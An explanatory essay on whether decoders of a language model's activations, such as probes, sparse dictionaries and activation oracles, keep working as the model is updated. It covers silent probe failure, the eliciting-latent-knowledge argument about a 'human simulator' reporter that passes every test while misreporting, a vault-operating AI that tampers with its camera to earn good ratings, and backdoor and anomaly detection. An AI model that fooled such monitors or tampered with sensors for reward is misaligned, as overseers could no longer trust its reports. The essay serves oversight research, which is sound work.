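# Whether a decoder of a model's internal representations can keep pace as the model becomes more capable

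## What a decoder is and how it can fall behind

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and produces new text from them. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. A decoder is a tool that converts activations into something a person can use, such as a warning label, a list of concepts or a sentence of English. Developers want decoders because a model's written output does not always show what led to it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a decoder on it and found internal signs that the model represented a situation as a test in transcripts that never mentioned a test.

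Engineers fit a decoder to one model, called the target model. The target's developer then compresses it, trains it further, and eventually replaces it with a more capable one. These changes raise the questions of whether the activations still contain the information, whether the old decoder can still read it, and whether anyone could tell if it couldn't. An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

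### Activations and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream, and most decoders read it at a chosen layer and a chosen token. The activation there, written *h*, is a list of *d* numbers, or equivalently a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

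A concept can correspond to a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "furriness". If *h* extends far along the furriness direction, the model at that layer represents the input as strongly involving fur. To measure how far *h* extends along a direction *w*, we multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and add the products, which gives *w·h*. One way to find such a direction is to subtract one vector from another. In the standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", and the shared difference serves as a direction for gender.

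The general claim that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has considerable evidence behind it, though *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that it is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. This matters for decoders because rotating every activation in a model by the same angle loses no information, yet a decoder fitted to the old directions would no longer match the new ones. Models also seem to need many more concepts than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, they represent these concepts with directions that are not at right angles to each other.

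### Three kinds of decoder

A probe is the simplest decoder. Researchers collect labelled inputs, run them through the target model, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for one label and low for the other. Each input gets one score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used at most 1,000 examples per probe, half of them positive where possible, to detect properties such as a harmful request or the presence of personal data. Probes take little enough compute to run on all traffic, but each covers only the property its labels mark. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that information is decodable, but not that the model uses it.

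Sparse dictionaries are trained without labels. Researchers collect a model's activations on a large body of text and train a small network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a feature. For a given activation, the dictionary gives the few features in the sum and their strengths. A person or another model still has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Some names are surprisingly specific, such as "genres of music that express discontent". But the list has a fixed length. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

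The newest decoders are themselves language models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in English about the target's activations, which are inserted into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions. The roughly one million training examples included questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the activation. A natural language autoencoder works without questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the target model. One copy describes *h* in a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild *h* from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt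 versions, but doesn't require the description to be true.

### What can change under a decoder

Even if the model doesn't change, a decoder can fail when the inputs get harder. For example, a probe fitted on school arithmetic may be applied to activations from research mathematics, which lie in a region its training examples didn't cover. This is called a distribution shift.

Routine updates such as quantization and fine-tuning change the model slightly. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and is meant to preserve its behaviour. Fine-tuning briefly trains the model further, on narrower data, to change its behaviour. The updated model's layers still correspond to the original's, so engineers can run the old probe without modification. Duan found that the probe mostly still works after quantization but often works less well after fine-tuning.

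Further training of the same network can form concepts that were barely present before. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from many points in training. The models had to track which item belongs to which name in a list. In the models with at least 1 billion parameters and usable snapshots, a new probe fitted at each snapshot recovered the right item more often as training went on. In the two smallest models, the probe ended at or barely above chance. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which other concepts, related to trustworthiness, became linearly separable early in training. A decoder fitted halfway through training may therefore be too early for some concepts, even if others have already formed.

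A new, more capable model may have more layers and longer vectors, and a probe with 4,000 weights cannot be applied to an activation with 8,000 numbers. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Engineers must then fit a new decoder or find a way to translate between the two spaces. The "anchored" probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) are meant to provide such a translation. Most of the careful measurements concern routine updates, because those are easy to test. But quantization adds no capability and fine-tuning usually adds little, so these results apply to more capable models mainly by analogy.

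### Losing accuracy and losing information

A frozen decoder stays the same after the target model changes. Refitting means training it again, wholly or in part, on the changed model's activations. The basic experiment in this area is to run the frozen and refitted decoders on the same inputs, usually comparing them by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means that it ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is chance.

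Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmful prompts close to (2, 0) and harmless ones close to (−2, 0). A probe that reads the first number and flags anything above zero separates them perfectly. Suppose an update then rotates all the activations by a quarter turn, so that harmful prompts sit near (0, 2) and harmless ones near (0, −2). This kind of movement is called drift. The frozen probe now reads roughly zero for both, and its AUC drops to about 0.5, which is chance level. A probe refitted to read the second number is perfect again, because the model lost no information in the rotation.

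If the update instead adds 3 to the first number everywhere, harmful prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. The probe now flags every harmless prompt, because their scores are above the threshold. AUC stays at 1 because it depends only on the ranking, which is unchanged. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a milder effect in practice. False alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in one case, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main comparisons.

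Ravulapalli and Chadha use a counterexample to show that a model can answer wrongly even when it contains the information needed to answer correctly. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a model give the score 0 to answer 0 and the score *Z* − 2 to answer 1. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always picks answer 0 and is wrong half the time. Yet adding 2 to the second score gives *Z* exactly. If a refitted decoder works on fresh examples, that proves the information is present. Failure is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the information may be in a form that this type of decoder cannot capture, or the researchers may have had too few examples.

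### Four ways of falling behind

Drift is the mildest way a decoder can fall behind. The information is still in the model, but its representation has changed, so the old decoder looks for it in the wrong place. Refitting the decoder solves the problem, and Duan's refitted probes recovered most of what the frozen ones had lost.

A decoder may also have no entry for a concept the model has newly learned, even if its existing entries are still accurate. Sparse dictionaries can miss such concepts because they have a fixed number of entries, and probes can miss them because someone must think of a property before training a probe for it. Refitting on the old labels does not solve this problem.

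It is harder to notice when a model has reorganised familiar concepts, because a probe for an old category can keep a high AUC after the model has stopped computing with that category. Doctors once diagnosed swelling of the body as "dropsy", but they now divide such patients among heart failure, kidney disease and other conditions. A clerk who still sorted modern records into dropsy and not-dropsy could likewise be quite accurate, but would miss the distinctions on which treatment depends.

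Finally, if refitting a decoder takes longer than the interval between new models, the decoder will always be out of date, even if each refit is done correctly. The time and compute needed vary enormously between decoders. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model of 8 billion parameters in 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and one for a model of 70 billion in 90 hours. A natural language autoencoder needs reinforcement learning on two copies of the target model, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that both training and running it take a lot of compute. For a developer that releases a new model every few months, these differences may determine which decoders get refitted at all.

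### Why silent failure matters most

When an update makes a decoder fail, the failure is usually hard to notice. This makes it more harmful than a crash or nonsense output, which engineers would see and fix by refitting the decoder. A probe, for example, returns a number for any vector of the right length. The operator in Shire and Kim's scenario still believes that the control flags 1% of harmless prompts, and Duan calls the failure of a frozen probe invisible unless someone measures again.

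Language-model decoders can write a plausible paragraph from a vague hint about the topic, so their explanations can stay fluent even as they become less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe explanations that named a particular king when the text had only mentioned his dynasty. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that over 75% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. This test compares claims with the text and not with the model's internal computation, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily a false account of the activation. The explanations also carried real information, since a separate language model given only these explanations picked the true continuation of the text out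 of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But good and bad claims are written in the same confident tone, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that an oracle's answers come with no measure of confidence, and had to construct one, for instance by sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed.

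Measuring again works where someone has the right answers. People can label whether a prompt is harmful, but they often can't label what a model internally takes to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for whether Claude represents a situation as a test. They checked instead that the decoder reported this more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often once they had made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it requires people to be able to guess which way the decoder's reports should change.

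### Reasons to expect either outcome

Decoders may keep pace because growing capability helps them too. Evan Hubinger described an early version of this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. On this view, weak models have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, while stronger models have crisper concepts that are easier to read. His example was InceptionV1, which was more advanced and more interpretable than another image classifier. Madsen and colleagues report a similar trend in language models across a thousandfold range of computing power, though they trained those models to be interpretable, and they work for Guide Labs, which has an interest in the result. Natural-language autoencoders strengthen the case because each begins as a copy of its target, so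 a more capable target automatically supplies a more capable decoder.

In the same 2019 account, however, Olah guessed that the trend holds up to about human level, after which concepts stay crisp but become alien. A decoder's output has to be in human terms, and people can correct it only where they know the answer. Where they don't, nobody can write the labels, and a decoder that reports what a human would believe would pass the same tests as one that reads the model. A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge calls the first kind a human simulator. Training by reconstruction needs no labels, but it rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation. When Lek and colleagues repeated that training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

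## The 2021 argument that a decoder can fail without showing it

The worry that a decoder could pass every test and still misreport what a model knows comes from a thought experiment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what happens when people train a decoder on questions they can answer and then rely on it for questions they can't. They ran no experiments but reasoned through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the decoder and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which that training would produce a bad decoder. The proposal loses if such a situation is possible, even if it is unlikely.

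### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many mechanical devices that no person could operate them well, so an AI system operates them. The system's central part is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted videos. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted rating.

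Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look perfect and get a high rating. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Roughly, a fact is latent knowledge if the model's computation tracks it and the model predicts better as a result, whether or not the fact ever appears in its output.

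The reporter is a decoder for this knowledge. It is an extra output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, developers could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching people's answers. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, as long as it does so clumsily. The developers hope the reporter's answers stay correct when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and his co-authors thought this plausible at first sight, and later researchers tested a version of it by training probes on easy questions and applying them to hard ones.

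### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the plan could fail, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the people judging it both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which and probabilities describing how strongly. Given the values of some variables, it can be used to calculate probabilities for the others. A person's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might lack that variable and instead have variables for what is at each point in space.

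One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. It finds where the predictor represents the diamond as being and checks whether that location is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

Suppose the weak AI hangs a crooked photograph of the diamond in front of the camera while someone takes the real one. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer that the diamond is gone, the first because the predictor's variables place it elsewhere and the second because a person would notice the crooked photograph. If a stronger AI hangs a flawless photograph, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. The training set contains no flawless photographs,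 because nobody could have labelled them correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score in training, and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Testing on held-out labelled examples would not reveal the failure, because people supply those labels too. The failure also goes unnoticed because the human simulator's answers fit the video and people agree with them, even though the predictor contains the information needed to correct those answers. How soon this matters depends on how capable the predictor is, because the two reporters give different answers only where the predictor represents something that people could not infer themselves.

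### Whether human understanding can keep up

One response is to collect labels from people who know more than the observer. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. Training on the operator's correct label penalises a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all 100 flaws. This second reporter fails only when an AI exploits something that no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory.

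People could try to close this gap by having AI assistants carry out research and explain the results, so that human understanding keeps pace with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and competent, but object that the research may take too much computing. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, changes a model's weights in whatever way reduces its errors, even if the result can't be explained. Research has to produce something people can understand, so there is no particular reason why it should yield the same knowledge as gradient descent for the same amount of computing.

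The example is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future AlphaFold might need far fewer resources to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. Biologists would then have excellent predictions but little idea of the reasons behind them. A human simulator trained with the assistants' help would use the best understanding people had reached within the budget, so it would fail on whatever the predictor had learned beyond that.

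### A model of the world without diamonds

If gradient descent finds better models of the world than research does, people might adopt its models as their own. The report describes a speculative method for this, imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. Ideally, the change would add knowledge about something like transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

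In the worst case, however, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. They compare the problem to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who simulate it. We could run the code and watch ourselves walk around, but we would still have to work out which part of the computation was a chair.

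They don't think this would be hopeless. People might need only a few years to match the code to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. But this is not yet a training procedure, because nobody has described how people would recognise the right match for whatever net they were given. A procedure that rewards matches for looking right could again produce a human simulator.

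A mismatch can arise because the predictor works at a lower level than people do, representing atoms where people think of objects. It may also work at a higher level, for example by forecasting what societies will do from principles that don't involve individuals' beliefs. The authors worried most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor relies on a tangle of correlations and rules of thumb that people would not recognise as concepts. The clerk who sorted patients into dropsy and not-dropsy had an easier problem, since a doctor could list the modern diagnoses that the old word covered.

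### Why a preference for simplicity can backfire

Since better labels cannot guarantee the right reporter, the builder turns to the training procedure itself. Engineers commonly add a penalty for complexity, so that training minimises

errors + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters make equally few errors, the simpler one wins. At first this seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people interpret videos.

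But the human simulator's length depends only on the people it simulates, while the direct translator's length depends on the predictor. The invented numbers below give each reporter's length in millions of bits.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter that the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 50 | Direct translator |
| Medium | 10 | 50 | Direct translator |
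| Large | 100 | 50 | Human simulator |

A developer who used this procedure on the small and medium predictors would get an honest reporter both times. On the large predictor, the same procedure would produce a dishonest one with an equally good training score. Success with earlier models is therefore only limited evidence that the procedure will work on the next one.

A translator gets longer when more steps separate the predictor's concepts from human ones. A translator that counts the people in a room has more to do if the predictor represents atoms than if it represents solid bodies. Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. Their imaginary people see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and explain the counts by supposing there are objects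 that drift, flicker or stay still. The direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and for large enough objects it is shorter than the direct translator.

Penalising computing time works somewhat better. The human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude, whereas the direct translator can take less time by reusing inferences the predictor has already made. This difference may grow with the predictor. The breaker replies that the training questions may require only easy inferences. The human simulator's running time then stays fixed as the predictor grows to, say, ten trillion variables, while the translator may have to consult more and more of them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether a clever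 choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

The builder can also penalise a reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video. But if a robber rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as either the truth or the human belief is settled would then finish before the honest one, and its answer would be wrong if the robber steals the diamond. This shortcut saves the most computation when the predictor is large, because each step of the predictor then takes more computation.

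### A decoder that survives every change

Christiano and colleagues also suggested penalising a reporter according to the number of different predictors with which it gives plausible answers. This is meant to count against the human simulator, which has to find only the actions and the video and so works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. A direct translator depends on how one predictor arranges its variables. It might, for example, report a diamond in the room whenever the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers would turn to nonsense if a developer's update rearranged them.

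A frozen decoder that stays accurate after every update may be reading the inputs, such as the wording of a harmful prompt, rather than what the model has inferred from them. Engineers would normally welcome that stability. Staying accurate doesn't prove that the decoder is only reading inputs, because a light update may leave the relevant variables in place, and a true translator would then stay accurate too. Failure doesn't prove that a decoder is a true translator either, because an update that changes how the model represents its inputs will also break a human simulator. The most informative experiment would rearrange how the model represents its inferences without changing how it represents its inputs, which is hard to do in a real network.

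The penalty can be justified in terms of length. A translator that fits only one predictor contains information about that predictor, so describing the two together takes less space than describing each separately. To continue with invented numbers, suppose that the large predictor takes 1,000 million bits to describe, and that 90 million of the translator's 100 million bits also help to describe it. Together they take 1,010 million. None of the human simulator's 50 million bits describe the predictor's internal structure, so that pair takes 1,050 million. The direct translator is now preferred because its pair is shorter, although it is the longer reporter on its own.

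The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator that works with only one predictor and so avoids the penalty. This reporter contains a stored description of that predictor and, before answering, compares it with the actual predictor, which takes only a few random spot checks. It outputs nonsense if they differ and otherwise answers exactly as the ordinary human simulator would. A decoder that breaks after an update is therefore not necessarily honest either.

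Whether the trick works depends on the length of the stored description. In the example above, storing it would add 1,000 million bits to the reporter and save as many on the predictor, so the total would stay at 1,050 million and training would still select the direct translator. But a predictor that does an enormous amount of computation can have a short description, as when it applies a few laws of physics to a vast number of atoms. Suppose the description takes only 40 million bits. The direct translator takes 100 million bits and can save at most 40 million on the predictor, so the total cannot fall below 100 million. The locked human simulator brings the total to 90 million, so training selects it instead. Christiano and colleagues didn't consider the question completely settled, because a real predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that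 description may never be short.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) discusses a variant that penalises reporters for even coming close to working with many predictors. A human simulator with a lock presumably does come close, since removing the lock would make it work with all of them. But when discussing related proposals, the same document describes a human simulator so scrambled that unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A lock scrambled like this might be just as hard to remove.

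### What a worst-case argument can establish

The argument shows that agreement with human labels cannot rule out that a decoder is a human simulator, and that several natural remedies fail in at least one possible world. It does not show that any existing decoder is a human simulator. How often the real world resembles the worlds where these remedies fail is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues thought the naive plan might work in practice, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that someone could solve the problem even in the worst case.

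They also doubted their most vivid example, a deep mismatch in physics where people think about objects and the model represents atoms. They thought this was not very likely. If it did occur, it would be an unusually good case for human research, and a suitable penalty might pick out the right translation fairly easily. They added that the mismatch in physics cannot grow without limit, because the physical world is only finitely complex. This weakens the third argument, since the clearest reasons to expect ever longer translations come from physics and the Game of Life. The messy mismatch that they feared more is harder to assess, because they could describe it only loosely. They pointed to the language models of 2021, in which researchers recognised some of the internal computation but not much of the rest, and they considered it possible that these models mostly used human concepts.

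The argument also assumes that training a reporter must take only a little more computing than training the predictor alone. Christiano and his co-authors wanted this because developers who skipped a more demanding method would have an advantage. If developers accepted much more computing and delay, or a law required all of them to, human research would have more time to catch up, and people could spend years looking for familiar objects in a finished model. More computing would help less with the complexity argument. It would allow a longer translator, but a training procedure that favors short reporters would still not select it.

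Finally, the setup uses a single reporter trained on human answers. Developers might instead build a chain of reporters, each trained with help from the one before, so that no step involves a large jump in capability. They might also train without human answers, as with decoders that learn to rebuild an activation from a text description.

### Whether a translator can outgrow its predictor

Soon after the report appeared, readers disputed how complex a direct translator could be. Critics argued that if there were no limit, the problem would have no solution, because any training procedure searches only up to some level of complexity. Christiano replied that the translator could grow without limit and still have only perhaps 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. His proposed reason was that if a model knows only what it uses to make better predictions, a translator should not need to be more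 complex than the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge, plus a fixed amount for the human concepts.

Critics answered that this covers only what the predictor computes explicitly. A predictor may represent the diamond's position and the vault's walls without ever comparing them, so the reporter must do the comparison itself. Other questions might need much longer calculations, and people could ask an unlimited number of questions. Critics also thought the definition of knowledge was too narrow. If a screen is in front of the camera, nothing that happens behind it affects the video, so by this definition a predictor that has represented the screen doesn't know whether anyone takes the diamond.

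The objection about the screen is sound, but it has limited force in the SmartVault. The screen affects the video, so the predictor represents it, and putting a screen in front of the camera is reason enough to reject a plan. For a short list of simple questions, Christiano's limit seems reasonable. It would keep a translator small enough to be practical, but it wouldn't make training produce one. A translator with 0.1% of its predictor's complexity is still more complex than a human simulator of 50 million bits once the predictor exceeds 50 billion bits.

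### Asking why the diamond appears on camera

By 2022, the Alignment Research Center had moved almost entirely to a different approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, instead of whether it is there. Researchers would first collect cases without tampering, in which the predictor forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond. They would then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it keeps making this forecast. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

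The normal reason the video keeps showing a diamond might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but that explanation no longer holds because the arrangement has changed. Someone could notice this without finding the part of the predictor that represents "diamond", which would avoid the translation problem that made the earlier proposals fail.

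The explanation may have several parts, and a few training cases may involve tampering that no one noticed. The researchers therefore choose a small number ε, larger than the share of such cases. They consider every set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour, and raise an alarm if any of these sets fails to account for a new case. Suppose that two ordinary mechanisms produce 60% and 39.9% of the training cases, tampering produces 0.1%, and ε is 1%. The two ordinary mechanisms together account for 99.9% of the cases, which is above the 99% threshold, so a new case of tampering triggers the alarm because this set does not account for it. Any set that reaches 99% must include both ordinary mechanisms, so a new case produced by either one does not trigger the alarm.

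The Alignment Research Center acknowledged large gaps in this plan. It had no adequate definition of an explanation, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible. The method could also flag legitimate behaviour. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against a robber would be as abnormal as tampering, and the method would flag both. This is a problem for a method meant to keep pace with capability, because more capable systems will probably succeed in unfamiliar ways more often.

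A possible remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, its presence explains both the picture and the weight. A robber has to fake the two separately, so they agree for a different reason. The researchers put this idea aside until they had a better account of explanation. In the meantime, they recommended experiments on backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model to change its behaviour. A good method should detect when a trigger has produced an output, rather than the model's ordinary computation. They expected existing models to provide hard tests of backdoor detection, but no hard cases of the original problem.

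## Training the decoder in step with the model

The 2021 proposals fit one reporter to one finished predictor. If that predictor is large, training that favors simple reporters may produce a human simulator. Developers could avoid this by starting to train the reporter while the predictor is still small and adjusting the reporter each time the predictor grows.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a prize contest for methods of eliciting latent knowledge and received 197 proposals. It gave prizes to entries that survived every counterexample it had published. Three winning entries, by Derek Shiller, by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and by Oam Patel, proposed training the reporter in step with the predictor.

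### A sequence of reporters

Developers would train a series of predictors M1, M2, …, MN, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, R1, R2, …, RN. The complexity penalty would apply only to what changes between one reporter and the next. For each new reporter, training would minimise roughly

errors + λ × complexity of the change from the previous reporter.

Suppose there are 199 predictors. A direct translator for M1 takes 100 bits, and each later predictor requires another 50 bits of changes, so the translator for M199 takes 100 + 198 × 50 = 10,000 bits. A human simulator takes 5,000 bits at any stage. If developers fit a reporter to M199 from scratch, the penalty favors the simulator. If they work through the sequence, the penalty favors the translator at every step, because the translator takes only 100 bits for M1, and updating it for each later predictor takes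 50 bits, while switching to the simulator would take about 5,000. The developers end up with a 10,000-bit translator that they could not have obtained in one step.

The proposal relies on a translator needing many bits to become a human simulator, however similar two successive predictors are, because it would have to acquire a description of how people interpret what they see. Smaller steps between predictors shorten the translator's updates but not that description. The steps needn't be very small in this example, since even with two jumps of 4,950 bits each, updating the translator would take fewer bits than switching to a human simulator.

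Developers have to settle each reporter before they train the next. If they chose the whole series at once to minimise the total change, they would get the human simulator, which takes 5,000 bits at the start and needs almost no changes afterwards, because the translator takes 10,000 bits over the series. If they ended up with a simulator partway through, the mistake would also be hard to reverse, since keeping it would require almost no change at the next step and returning to a translator could require thousands of bits.

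According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers hold an informal version of this view. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because staying honest would take smaller updates than switching to dishonesty.

### When a second way of predicting appears

The Alignment Research Center replied that a translator's length can jump even when the predictor changes smoothly. In its example, again from the Game of Life, one predictor might track every cell and another might track gliders, patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. There may be no mode of prediction halfway between these two.

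A predictor can still move gradually from one mode to the other by averaging their forecasts:

forecast = (1 − w) × cell forecast + w × glider forecast.

If *w* rises from 0 to 1 over many steps, the predictor barely changes at each step. But a translator that reads cells can't read the glider mode at all, so it needs a new part for it. Suppose this part takes 8,000 bits and a human simulator for the same cases takes 5,000.

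While *w* is small, the reporter can ignore the glider mode and lose little accuracy. Suppose that training penalizes one wrong answer as much as 1,000 bits of added complexity. Ignoring the new mode then gives the lowest total penalty as long as it causes fewer than five wrong answers. Above five, adding the simulator lowers the penalty, whereas adding the translator would do so only above eight. Training therefore adds the simulator first, which removes the errors that would have justified adding the translator.

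The result is a mixed reporter, which translates the predictor's representation where the predictor uses cells and simulates a person where it uses gliders. This reporter would pass any test on cases that the cell mode handles. As *w* approaches 1, the cell mode disappears, and the honest part of the reporter has nothing left to translate.

An intermediate mode might prevent this. For example, the predictor might track most of the grid as gliders but use cells where it needs more detail, such as around a collision. It would then need a way to convert gliders into cells. The reporter could reuse that conversion and keep its existing translation from cells into human terms, perhaps for 100 bits instead of 8,000. The Alignment Research Center considered this possibility but thought a predictor might not develop such a conversion. In the cases that worried the Center, it could easily assume that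 the predictor would gain more accuracy by using the same capacity to improve the new mode, until that mode replaced the old one.

### What real training would have to be like

The counterexample applies to a real network only if training produces a second mode that shares little with the first. This is possible, but gradient descent changes existing weights a little at a time, and later layers use what earlier layers have computed. If a network recognises gliders by combining its own cell variables, a reporter may be able to trace the same connections from gliders back to cells. The counterexample is most plausible where the new mode works directly from the input without using the old concepts.

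Translating the new mode would also have to take more bits than simulating a person. Simulation may take unusually few bits with a language model, because predicting what people write requires some model of what they believe, and a reporter could use that model instead of storing its own. If this reduced the switch to a human simulator from 5,000 bits to 40, the switch would take fewer bits than even a routine 50-bit update, and the sequence would fail without any new mode. The proposal therefore depends on the reporter being unable to use the predictor's model of human beliefs.

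Developers also need a series of predictors in which each differs only slightly from the one before, such as snapshots from a single training run. A separately trained successor doesn't continue that series, so developers would have to start again from its own early snapshots. The total training time depends on how much of the previous decoder each update can reuse. An activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours to train, so training 199 of them from scratch would take about 2,000 hours. Small updates should take much less time.

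### Recording each concept when it first appears

A related proposal has the reporter track the network's concepts during training and record when each one appears. This addresses a problem that affects even reporters that never simulate a person, because they still have to match words with parts of the predictor. If human answers are the only evidence, training may settle on any match under which those answers are true. It could match "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs if the eggs happened to be in the right places. For a fixed number of answers, a larger predictor offers more of these accidental matches.

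A concept's history can help rule out wrong interpretations of it. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Similarly, we can more easily tell what a variable in a network stands for if we know when it appeared and which training data produced it. For example, developers who are about to train a network to recognise cats can watch for a new cat detector and label it when it forms.

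People could not do this by hand for a large network, so developers would train the reporter to imitate experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts carry out its computation. When asked about part of the network, the reporter would receive that part's current weights and activations, its earlier states, and the reporter's previous interpretations of those states. It would also receive the past, current and upcoming training data. The hope is to understand the network fully while it is simple and maintain that understanding as it grows.

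This could help with the glider problem. A reporter that examined every part of the network might find the glider mode while *w* was still 1%, and developers would then know they needed a new translation. But the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, and the experts' methods would have to improve a great deal before they could interpret a whole network. The proposal also assumes that the network never reorganises its concepts so thoroughly that earlier interpretations become useless. A jump to a new mode of prediction could be such a reorganisation.

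### Requiring human-compatible concepts

Developers could also try to stop the model from forming unfamiliar concepts. An early suggestion was to score a model partly on how easily researchers could understand its internals. A model with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then outscore one that predicted equally well but had no recognisable concepts.

Christiano and his co-authors objected that ruling out unfamiliar concepts could make the model less accurate, and that a developer who skipped the requirement would then have a better product. They accepted that the method might work in practice if the loss of accuracy was small and developers agreed not to skip it. They also pointed out that a score for interesting internals could produce neurons that look interesting but play no part in the model's predictions.

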